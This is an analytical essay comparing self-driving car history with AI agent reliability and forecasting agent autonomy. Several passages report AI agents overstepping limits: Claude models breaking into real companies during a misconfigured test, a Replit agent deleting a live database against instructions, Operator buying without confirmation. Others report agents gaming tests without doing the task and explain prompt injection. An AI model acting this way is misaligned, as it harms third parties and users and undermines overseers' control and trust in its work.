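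Tasks that require judgment are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in the November update METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect models to lag on such tasks, because developers train them largely by rewarding answers that a computer can verify. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, from a lower starting point.

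METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit that text, and METR approved the final version.

Agents can also ask when they are unsure, like a Waymo that sends a question to a remote assistant. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's customer data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. That is a good sign, but the figure leaves out the times it should have asked and carried on instead. In the failure formula, h depends on both the questions the agent asks and the ones it should have asked.

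Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that their targets were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to "motivated reasoning", so more experience of real networks might not have been enough to stop them.

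## Is self-driving a good guide to AI agents?

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether the slow arrival of self-driving cars means other kinds of AI will also arrive slowly. Self-driving cars and AI agents both gave impressive demonstrations long before they were reliable. But unlike a car journey, much office work can be checked before it does any harm and redone if it is wrong. Agents have improved enough since 2025 that several of these arguments can now be tested.

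### Why driving might be a good guide

In April 2019 Elon Musk forecast more than a million robotaxis for the following year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks correctly predicted that Tesla would have none. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the abilities of a person, would be able to drive, so it can't arrive before machines that drive as well as people do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away.

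The argument holds if general intelligence includes driving, but it doesn't apply to less general AI. An agent can write software without being able to drive, and the best models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on software tasks, while no company sells a car that drives itself everywhere. Brooks also assumed that progress in general AI wouldn't affect Urmson's estimate. Waymo has since put a general model into its cars, so better general AI could shorten the 30 years.

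Brooks told a reader that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". Vance (2022) made the same point with numbers in *Humans are very reliable agents*. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion, or ten nines of reliability. Vance's example of a very reliable language model was about 99.997% reliable, or four and a half nines.

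Readers objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and three things can still prevent a death: the driver brakes, another driver swerves, or the car's structure absorbs the blow. If each fails independently one time in 100, one decision in ten billion leads to a death, which is Vance's figure. The driver's decisions supply only four of the ten nines, and the safeguards supply the rest. An agent could likewise be far less reliable than ten nines if the system around it kept enough of its mistakes from causing harm.

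Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made the best-known version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the product was close. It took much longer because of what he calls the march of nines, in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and his team at Tesla added perhaps two or three in five years. He thinks production software resembles driving because one mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

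The rule of thumb that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work is optimistic. Under the power law for unseen situations, each nine takes a fixed multiple of the experience so far, such as 100 times at β = 2. The two agree only if experience grows exponentially, as it does when a fleet keeps multiplying in size.

Karpathy also said in October 2025 that coding agents still felt like elementary-school pupils, but he changed his mind about their ability within months. Willison (2026) quotes his remark that it was hard to communicate how much AI had changed programming in two months, and dates the turning point to November 2025. Karpathy kept his view of reliability, though. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his later views, he says professionals who use agents must keep the old quality standard and remain responsible for the software.

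*What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) compared the mood of the AI industry in January 2025 with that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Eight years later, Waymo's fleet is roughly 6% of that number. So far the AI industry has not stalled in the same way, since the longest time horizon rose from under an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

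### The speed limit on learning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University explain the slowness of self-driving differently in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets them drive on harder roads, where they collect better data. But the loop took two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes have serious consequences and agents have to learn from real use.

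In a conversation published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra that strong transfer from games and simulations to open-ended work would count against this view. So would an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was slow and expensive because it triple-checked everything. He had seen no sign in 2025 that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

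Agents have improved fastest at programming, but this still fits the theory. A coding agent can try something, run the tests and try again without leaving the computer, so its feedback loop is closer to AlphaZero's than to a self-driving car's.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped measure reliability directly, in a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. The current version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service, where the agent follows set policies, but barely on open-ended tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. This supports the speed limit, although a third of the score is for consistency, which includes taking the same steps at the same cost each time. Users may not care if the agent reaches the right answer by a different route.

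### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets and lost, because only Phoenix clearly qualified in time. Waymo alone served 14 cities by September 2026, so the taxis reached ten cities about three years late. When he conceded in 2023, his median estimate was that reaching ten of the 50 largest cities would take another two and a half years, which was wrong by months at most.

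In 2023, Christiano thought he should have forecast 30% to 40% in 2016, rather than 60%. He accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much larger than it looks from outside, and expected this to be true throughout machine learning. But he expected reliability to hold back software engineering less than driving. Most driving is easy, and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the few minutes that aren't. Software engineers can write tests and think before they commit to anything.

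His bets are weak evidence either way, because one industry's delay is a single example. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much the tests and the extra time help.

### Checking, retrying and undoing

Suppose an agent does a task correctly 90% of the time, and an automatic test accepts all correct work and catches 99% of failures. The agent repeats the task until its work passes. On each attempt, the chance of correct work that passes is 0.9, and the chance of wrong work that passes is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. About 0.11% of accepted work is therefore wrong (0.001/0.901). The test raises the share of correct work from 90% to about 99.89% without any improvement in the agent. A car can't do this, because it can't drive through a junction repeatedly and discard the failed attempts.

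The gain depends on how good the test is. If it catches only 80% of the failures, about 2.2% of accepted work is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't learn to pass the test without doing the task, but METR has seen agents do this.

Brooker's *be right* (2026) describes tools for making such tests stronger. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon, which sells several of the tools he lists. Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as that a sorting program never loses an item, against many automatically generated inputs. Other tools use the proof checker Lean to reason about what a piece of code can do. They can rule out a whole class of faults, including ones nobody has met, so they work on rare situations as well as common ones. All these tools depend on someone stating the right property, and many office tasks have none that anyone can write down.

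The ability to undo a mistake is a separate safeguard. A company can restore a deleted file or an earlier version of a program if it kept a copy, but it can't unsend an email and may not get its money back after a purchase. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both were ordinary office work, and neither action was safely reversible when the agent took it.

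Rabanser and colleagues therefore separate agents that help a person from agents that act alone. A 90% success rate may be useful when a person approves the output, and they credit this human review for the wide use of coding assistants. The same rate may be unacceptable in a customer-service system whose answer is final, if its failures are unpredictable. Christiano's argument applies best to agents that help a person, which are also less autonomous.

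### Where software is harder than driving

A fault in software can reach everyone who uses it, whereas a car crash harms the people nearby. Software agents also work faster than drivers. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out to Karpathy that a coding agent that makes one serious mistake per seven years of human work would make that mistake in far less than seven years. If a company ran 1,000 agents, each doing the work of ten people, they would do 10,000 person-years of work a year and, at that rate, make about four serious mistakes a day.

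AI agents' mistakes may not be independent, because all the agents may be copies of one model. An oddly worded invoice that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Human staff would misread it in different ways, and some would notice the odd wording.

Some people also create rare situations on purpose. Protesters found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and Karpathy expects agents to meet equivalents. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. If a hidden instruction works one time in 1,000, the agent has three nines of reliability against it. An attacker who sends 10,000 emails would still succeed about ten times, and could then reuse the wording that worked. Ordinary road hazards don't adapt in this way. In the failure formula, attackers raise ν, the share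 of newly created situations, and choose the cases where g is highest.

An office agent also has no natural operating domain. A robotaxi company can decline trips outside its map, but users can type any request into a general agent, and Karpathy calls driving one line of work among thousands. An employer can create a domain, however. Brooker describes fixed rules, enforced outside the model, on which tools an agent may use and how. A rule capping refunds at $50 holds however the customer words the request and whatever the agent concludes. Like a platform door, such a rule also restricts the service to what someone prepared for.

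### Reasoning about unfamiliar situations

For most of the history of self-driving, systems could handle a situation only after encountering it or something very like it. General models have been trained on text and video covering far more situations than any car has encountered. Patel suggested to Karpathy that this gives them the common sense that earlier systems lacked, so sending an agent into a new field would be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models generalise that well. If Patel is right, g in the failure formula has fallen, and the length of the tail matters less than it used to.

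For self-driving cars, g should have room to fall. Henry Liu, who described the curse of rarity with Feng, has estimated that about 95% of the situations in which a self-driving car crashes or can't continue on its own are routine for a human driver.

Waymo now uses a general model for such cases. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a component, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire ahead, where knowing which lanes are free is not enough to decide what to do. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher showed Gemini a video of a flock of birds taking off in front of a car, and it advised slowing down. Waymo also practises on rare scenes made by a simulator built on Genie 3, a general video model, which can produce a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information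 On Driving Simulation* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that this lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed. Narayanan said this kind of transfer would count against his view, but these are demonstrations, and Waymo has not published how many failures they prevent.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model trained to write out what it observed and why that called for a particular action. In simulation, it had 25% fewer close encounters and left the road 35% less often than a similar model that planned only a path. A 25% reduction is about an eighth of a nine. If g fell by that much, the benefit would equal that of 1.8 times as much experience at β = 2 and 4.2 times as much at β = 1.25, as long as few new situations are being created. Better generalisation therefore helps most when the tail is heaviest.

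Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested models on rare scenes they collected over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A safe path that ignores the instruction, such as going straight when told to turn right, scores about 4.

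| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | Driving model without reasoning | 2.74 |
| UniAD | Driving model without reasoning | 3.29 |
| DMAD | Driving model without reasoning | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Driving model with reasoning | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General model | 4.05 |
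| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General model | 4.18 |

Three small general models with no special training in driving did better than all three driving models that don't reason. This is the best evidence that broad knowledge can replace some encounters with rare situations. The scores are still low, and the test only compares a planned path with reference paths, so none of the models has to cope with other drivers reacting to it.

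The written reasoning may not be what helps. When Wagner and colleagues removed it from Alpamayo 2, the score rose slightly, to 5.10. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one stated action differed from the planned path. For eight of the ten models, using a simple program to carry out the stated actions led to better driving than following the model's own path. So the models often stated a sound plan but didn't follow it, although the two Alpamayo models, which drove best, did better than their stated plans. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved paths in rare scenes by training models to link each decision to the objects in view that called for it.

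Response time is another limit in a car. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that models like these are too slow for real-time control and judge space poorly, so a faster system does the immediate driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that even the largest models still hallucinate and that a car has no "refresh" button. Waymo's long head start gives it a reason to say this, but its own record supports the claim. Sullivan's *As AI enters the real world* (2026) cites a recall of about 4,000 Waymos after 13 incidents in April and May in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs or between cones closing a lane. Waymo had announced its Gemini-trained component months earlier.

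Most of these limits don't apply to an office agent. It can run on the largest model in a data centre and take an hour over a decision, and its plan and its action are often the same text. So reasoning should cut g more for agents than for cars. Rabanser and colleagues found that models that reason are generally more reliable than those that don't. But many models still fail when someone merely rephrases an instruction, which a person would hardly consider a new situation. Recent models are much better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on the open-ended tasks they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Reasoning can also lead an agent to act wrongly, as it did with the Claude models that broke into real companies.

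### Which agent work resembles which history

How well the history of self-driving, aircraft or insulin delivery applies to an AI agent depends on what happens when the agent stops and whether anyone can catch a mistake before it takes effect.

| Work | Check before it takes effect | If the agent stops | Closest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a test copy, proofs, repeatable data analysis | Often automatic | Someone starts it again | None |
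| Reordering stock, adjusting server capacity | Little, but a measurement soon reveals errors | The last setting stays for hours or days | Insulin dosing |
| Refunds, bookings, online purchases | Rare | A customer waits for a person | Driverless taxis |
| Changing a live payment system, fighting a cyberattack | Partial, through rehearsal | Damage may continue or get worse | Airliners |
| Legal advice, hiring, business strategy | Only someone's judgment | Usually little harm | None |

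Self-driving is the worst guide to agents that work on code in a test copy, because they can fail many times with almost no consequences. Agents have also improved fastest at this kind of work.

Stock control resembles insulin dosing in both its frequent measurements and its delays. A shop can't recall a lorry that is on its way, just as a pump can't remove insulin it has delivered. Faster deliveries might reduce errors more than a better agent would.

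Handling refunds and bookings is the agent work most like driving. The agent deals with strangers, its mistakes affect one customer at a time, and it can nearly always stop and call a person. In the customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A company could follow Waymo by permitting only a narrow set of actions and keeping a small staff to answer the agent's questions.

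An agent halfway through changing a live payment system is more like an airliner in flight than a car, since stopping may leave the system unusable. Airlines handle this with a second pilot, but a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistake. A different model, or an engineer who knows the system, would be more independent.

Legal advice is unlike insulin delivery, aircraft or cars because a bad contract clause may go unnoticed for years, so the agent gets almost no feedback. Narayanan distinguishes legal tasks that are easier to check, such as searching and translating documents, from interpreting the law. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Refusing those questions would have been safe and easy, but the chatbot would have had to recognise them first.

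## Forecasting agent autonomy from the histories

An agent that handles refunds works much like a driverless taxi, and one that changes a live payment system is more like an airliner, but these comparisons don't show when agents will be able to work autonomously. Three methods give dates ranging from 2027 to beyond 2040. The first extends the trend in agents' time horizons, the second applies the power law for rare situations, and the third assumes that agents will take about as long as earlier machines did. The dates differ mostly because the methods imply different times for each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%.

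### Extending the trend

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in the time a person would need. Its success on a task of length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. At high success rates, the longest task it can do is about 1.44 × h × the failure rate that people will accept.

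METR's longest horizon of 27 hours therefore shrinks to about 23 minutes at 99% success and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. For an agent to complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, h would have to grow 69-fold, or 6.1 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, this takes 22 months, and each further nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, or 12 months. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. At seven months, each nine takes nearly two years.

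| Success rate | Longest task now | 27-hour tasks, 3.6-month doubling | 27-hour tasks, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | Now | Now |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | September 2029 | May 2032 |

These dates are too early, because agents' time horizons shrink faster than a constant hazard implies as the required success rate rises. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured about a fifth. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures are about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, or about a tenth.

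Some of that gap is measurement error. METR explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one, and that errors in the human times have the same effect. When METR adjusted for those errors, four ways of fitting the curve gave ratios between 5 and 6 for the same model, still well above the 3.1 expected under a constant hazard.

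If the true ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 5, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds on METR's curve to about 8 minutes at 99% success. If the ratio is 10, it corresponds to 47 seconds. At the fast doubling time, it would then take 28 to 40 months for agents to reach 99% success on 27-hour tasks, which puts the date between March 2029 and March 2030. Each further nine of reliability would take another 14 to 20 months.

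Ord did make one good forecast from the model. He expected the 80% horizon to reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the 80% horizon passed an hour in February 2026. Horizons had doubled faster than he assumed, which made up for the wider gap between the two.

METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, because agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. It based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. With that cap, an agent could not complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time in one attempt, so the last row of the table would never come true. People would miss that standard too, which is one reason employers check work.

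Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate. He now thinks agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). On this view agents fail mostly near the start, so they do worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than the half-life rule predicts. Gus Hamilton's refit of METR's data, which Zhao cites, supports a range of such curves. They give a 27-hour model a 99% horizon of 1.4 to 15 minutes.

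Zhao shows that METR's curves are not enough to determine whether the hazard really falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, produces the same curve as tasks that get safer as they go on. The forecast average success rate is the same either way, but the user's best response differs. If tasks differ in difficulty, the user should learn which ones to delegate. If the hazard is highest at the start of each task, the user should check the agent's early steps and then leave it alone.

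In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps shared by the short and long versions. A long job was therefore harder from the beginning, and splitting it up might help. The tasks were artificial, so this may not hold for office work.

More basically, the trend may not last. METR has seen no sign of slowing, but a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first, and METR notes that small changes in the early data can move its estimated ceiling enormously. Fithian found that task difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. The 99% horizon is now in or near that range, so it could jump to half an hour after a modest improvement and then grow much more slowly.

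The trend also comes from well-defined tasks. On the research that OpenAI delegates to agents, the estimated 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October 2026. If that growth rate continued, agents would not complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time until about 2036. Two data points are too few for a ten-year forecast, but they are a reason not to infer reliability from the 50% trend.

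Naam compares matching models and finds that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if the trend holds, real work would lag behind the benchmark by 18 months at the fast doubling time or three years at the slow one. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

### Running down the tail

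The power law for unseen situations offers a theory of why agents fail, which simply extending a trend does not require. If failures are proportional to experience to the power −a, and experience multiplies by G each year, each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold drop in failures) takes 1/(a × log₁₀ G) years. The exponent a is 0.5 for a fairly light tail (β = 2) and 0.2 for a heavy one (β = 1.25).

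| Growth in experience per year | Years per nine, a = 0.5 | Years per nine, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 2 | 5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 16.6 |

The faster trend, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, adds a nine of reliability every year. That requires experience to grow 100-fold a year if the tail is light and 100,000-fold if it is heavy. The seven-month trend almost exactly fits a light tail and tenfold yearly growth in experience. Anyone who expects the faster trend to continue at high success rates must therefore believe either that office work has few rare situations or that agents handle them well without having met them before.

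Tenfold growth is generous compared with the earlier machines. Waymo's weekly rides grew about fivefold a year between May 2023 and April 2025, and have not quite doubled each year since. Agents can multiply faster because a company can start another copy in seconds. It can also have them practise on invented tasks, but these, like simulators, contain only what somebody thought of. Nobody has measured β for office work, so the choice between the two columns is a guess.

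New situations can stop the decline altogether. Suppose an agent fails at everything unfamiliar and has no fallback. At the start, 10% of its tasks are of old kinds that it hasn't met. Another 0.5% are always of kinds too new for it to have learned. Its experience grows tenfold a year, and a = 0.5.

| Year | Failure rate if nothing new appears | Failure rate with 0.5% new situations |
|---|---|---|
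| 0 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.51% |

After two years the two agents look similar, and the second could be mistaken for one with a slightly heavier tail. After six years the second fails 51 times as often as the first. More experience won't help it, but an automatic test that catches 99% of its failures would immediately cut its rate from 0.51% to 0.005%. This method therefore gives very different answers for work that a computer can check and work that it can't. It also ignores better reasoning, which would lower g in the failure formula and could add a nine of reliability without any extra experience.

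### The histories as a reference class

Another method is to forecast from how long earlier machines took to go from supervised use to unsupervised use within limits, without considering how agents work. The change took nine and a half years for insulin systems, a little over ten for Tesla, 11 for Waymo and 13 for metro trains. Airliners have not yet made it.

There are four cases if driving is counted once. If AI agents are a fifth draw from the same distribution, their waiting time is equally likely to fall into any of the five gaps around the other four. That gives a 20% chance that agents take less than 9.5 years and a 60% chance that they take less than 13. Counting from early 2025, when the best agent had a horizon of about 50 minutes, those periods end in late 2034 and early 2038.

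This forecast is already wrong for some work. Agents write and test code in a separate copy of a program with nobody watching each step, and they reached this limited form of unsupervised use in a year or two. The forecast is more plausible for work that resembles the four cases, where a mistake does harm as soon as the machine makes it.

The forecast also assumes that calendar years are the right unit. Waymo took about a decade to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is 400,000 hours, or about 200 working years. A company running 1,000 agents, each doing the work of ten people, would accumulate 200 working years in about a week. If we measure by experience instead, the histories imply that agents should have caught up already.

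Effort can also be measured in money. The heaviest users of coding agents among AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. About 1,700 people spending at that rate every working day would match Cruise's $10 billion in a year. By this measure, AI agents could receive as much effort in a year or two as robotaxis did in a decade.

None of these units explains all four histories. Progress in insulin delivery depended on finding a way round slow insulin, and removing the second pilot from airliners still depends on proof that software can do the job. Running more copies of the software speeds up neither. For driving, the number of failures that people noticed and repaired probably matters most. Waymo had thousands of cars on the road when its school bus problem appeared, and still needed at least four months to deal with it.

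How long it takes to show that an agent is reliable depends on how soon its mistakes come to light. If a test marks each attempt at once, an afternoon is enough for the 3,000 error-free attempts that would show 99.9% reliability. If the agent prepares tax returns and the tax office finds errors two years later, the proof takes two years, however many agents the company runs. By then the company will have replaced the model, and the evidence may no longer apply.

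### Published forecasts and targets

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the most detailed dates. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) updates forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He assumed that time horizons were doubling every four months and that the milestone needed an 80% horizon of one year, down from the three years he had required before.

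If the best 80% horizon is now between 2.7 and 5.4 hours, it must double about nine times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in the second half of 2029. Reaching it by mid-2028 would require the trend to speed up, for instance because AI does more of the research.

The group later named this as a weakness. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

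The forecast dates changed again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Such an AI would let a company do better with automated researchers alone than with a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the latest evidence. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

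Most of that change came from one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Because the forecast moved a year or more on evidence that is hard to inspect, it could easily move back.

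In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. That system would also work under human supervision.

Extrapolating the two doubling times to March 2028 gives a 50% horizon of 130 to 590 hours, or roughly 3 to 15 working weeks. OpenAI could plausibly call such a system a researcher, but it might still need supervision. A month after OpenAI declared the intern finished, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

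| Source and date | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

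The extrapolations behind the dates in the table have no separate term for rare situations. For coding and AI research this may do little harm, because people or tests can check most of the output and an agent can try again. The omission matters much more for all white-collar work, which includes paying suppliers and advising patients. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for that work holds only if very capable AI learns to handle unfamiliar situations in general, so that nobody has to work through them one by one. Karpathy's march of nines and Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit assume a long tail but give no dates. Naam's argument that messy work lags far behind benchmarks comes closest to a long-tail forecast with numbers.

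Past forecasts have erred by predicting progress that was too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. In August 2026, even their group's most aggressive model assigned a probability of less than 4% to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

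Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low, but METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her first forecast.

### Checkable work and irreversible work

The probabilities below are based on judgements about how much weight each of the three methods deserves, because no formula combines them. They apply only if no government or company halts development.

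For work that is reversible and easy to check, the forecast should rest mostly on the trend. A reasonable milestone is an agent that completes a 40-hour software task unaided nine times out of ten. Assuming a constant hazard and the fast doubling time gives a date of November 2027, while using METR's measured curves and the slow doubling time gives one as late as April 2030. For tidy tasks like METR's, even odds of reaching the milestone by the end of 2028 seem fair. Ordinary company software is messier, and the lag of 18 months to three years found above moves the even-odds date to about the end of 2030. There, agents have perhaps a one-in-five chance of not reaching the milestone until after 2035, mainly because the 80% horizon on real work has barely moved.

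Irreversible work needs a stricter milestone. One would be an agent that pays bills, changes live systems and files legal documents across the whole range of a job, and makes fewer than one serious mistake in 1,000 hour-long tasks with nobody approving its actions or standing by.

Extrapolating the trend gives a date for this between 2028 and 2033. If such an agent would fail one task in ten today, the power law gives the end of 2030 with a light tail and the end of 2036 with a heavy one, or never if new situations alone cause more than one failure in 1,000. The reference class gives a 60% chance by early 2038. A fair compromise is a 50% chance by 2036, with a 20% chance by 2030 to allow for AI-driven research speeding up progress, and a 25% chance that it hasn't happened by 2045.

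Conditional autonomy should come much earlier. There seems to be at least an even chance that by the end of 2028 most large retailers will let an agent issue refunds up to a fixed limit, with a small staff handling unusual cases.

Several measurements would change these dates, and OpenAI's next set of figures will probably arrive first. The 80% horizon on its researchers' tasks will be about 85 minutes in October 2027 if it starts doubling every five months, or about 23 minutes if it keeps to its recent pace.

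| Work | What to watch | Sooner if | Later if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 80% horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks, October 2027 | Over an hour | Under 25 minutes |
| Checkable | Ratio of METR's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon | 5 or less | 10 or more |
| Checkable | Failure rate on tasks that take people a minute or two | Falls tenfold every year or two | Sticks near 0.5% |
| Irreversible | Serious errors in one company's unchanged service | Keep falling as volume grows | Level off, with new situations causing most of them |
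| Irreversible | Share of its own errors that an agent flags before acting | Climbs above 90% | Stays flat while average success improves |
| Irreversible | Success rate of instructions hidden in emails and web pages | Falls even as attackers adapt | Recovers after each fix |
| Irreversible | Terms of insurance for agents' mistakes | Insurers drop the demand for human approval | A serious accident, badly reported, ends cover as the dragging incident ended Cruise's service |

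Remote help for robotaxis also belongs on the list, because Waymo's cars do irreversible work and have done so for longer than any office agent. If Waymo published figures showing that its cars' requests for help were falling steadily on unchanged streets, the forecast for irreversible work would move a few years earlier.
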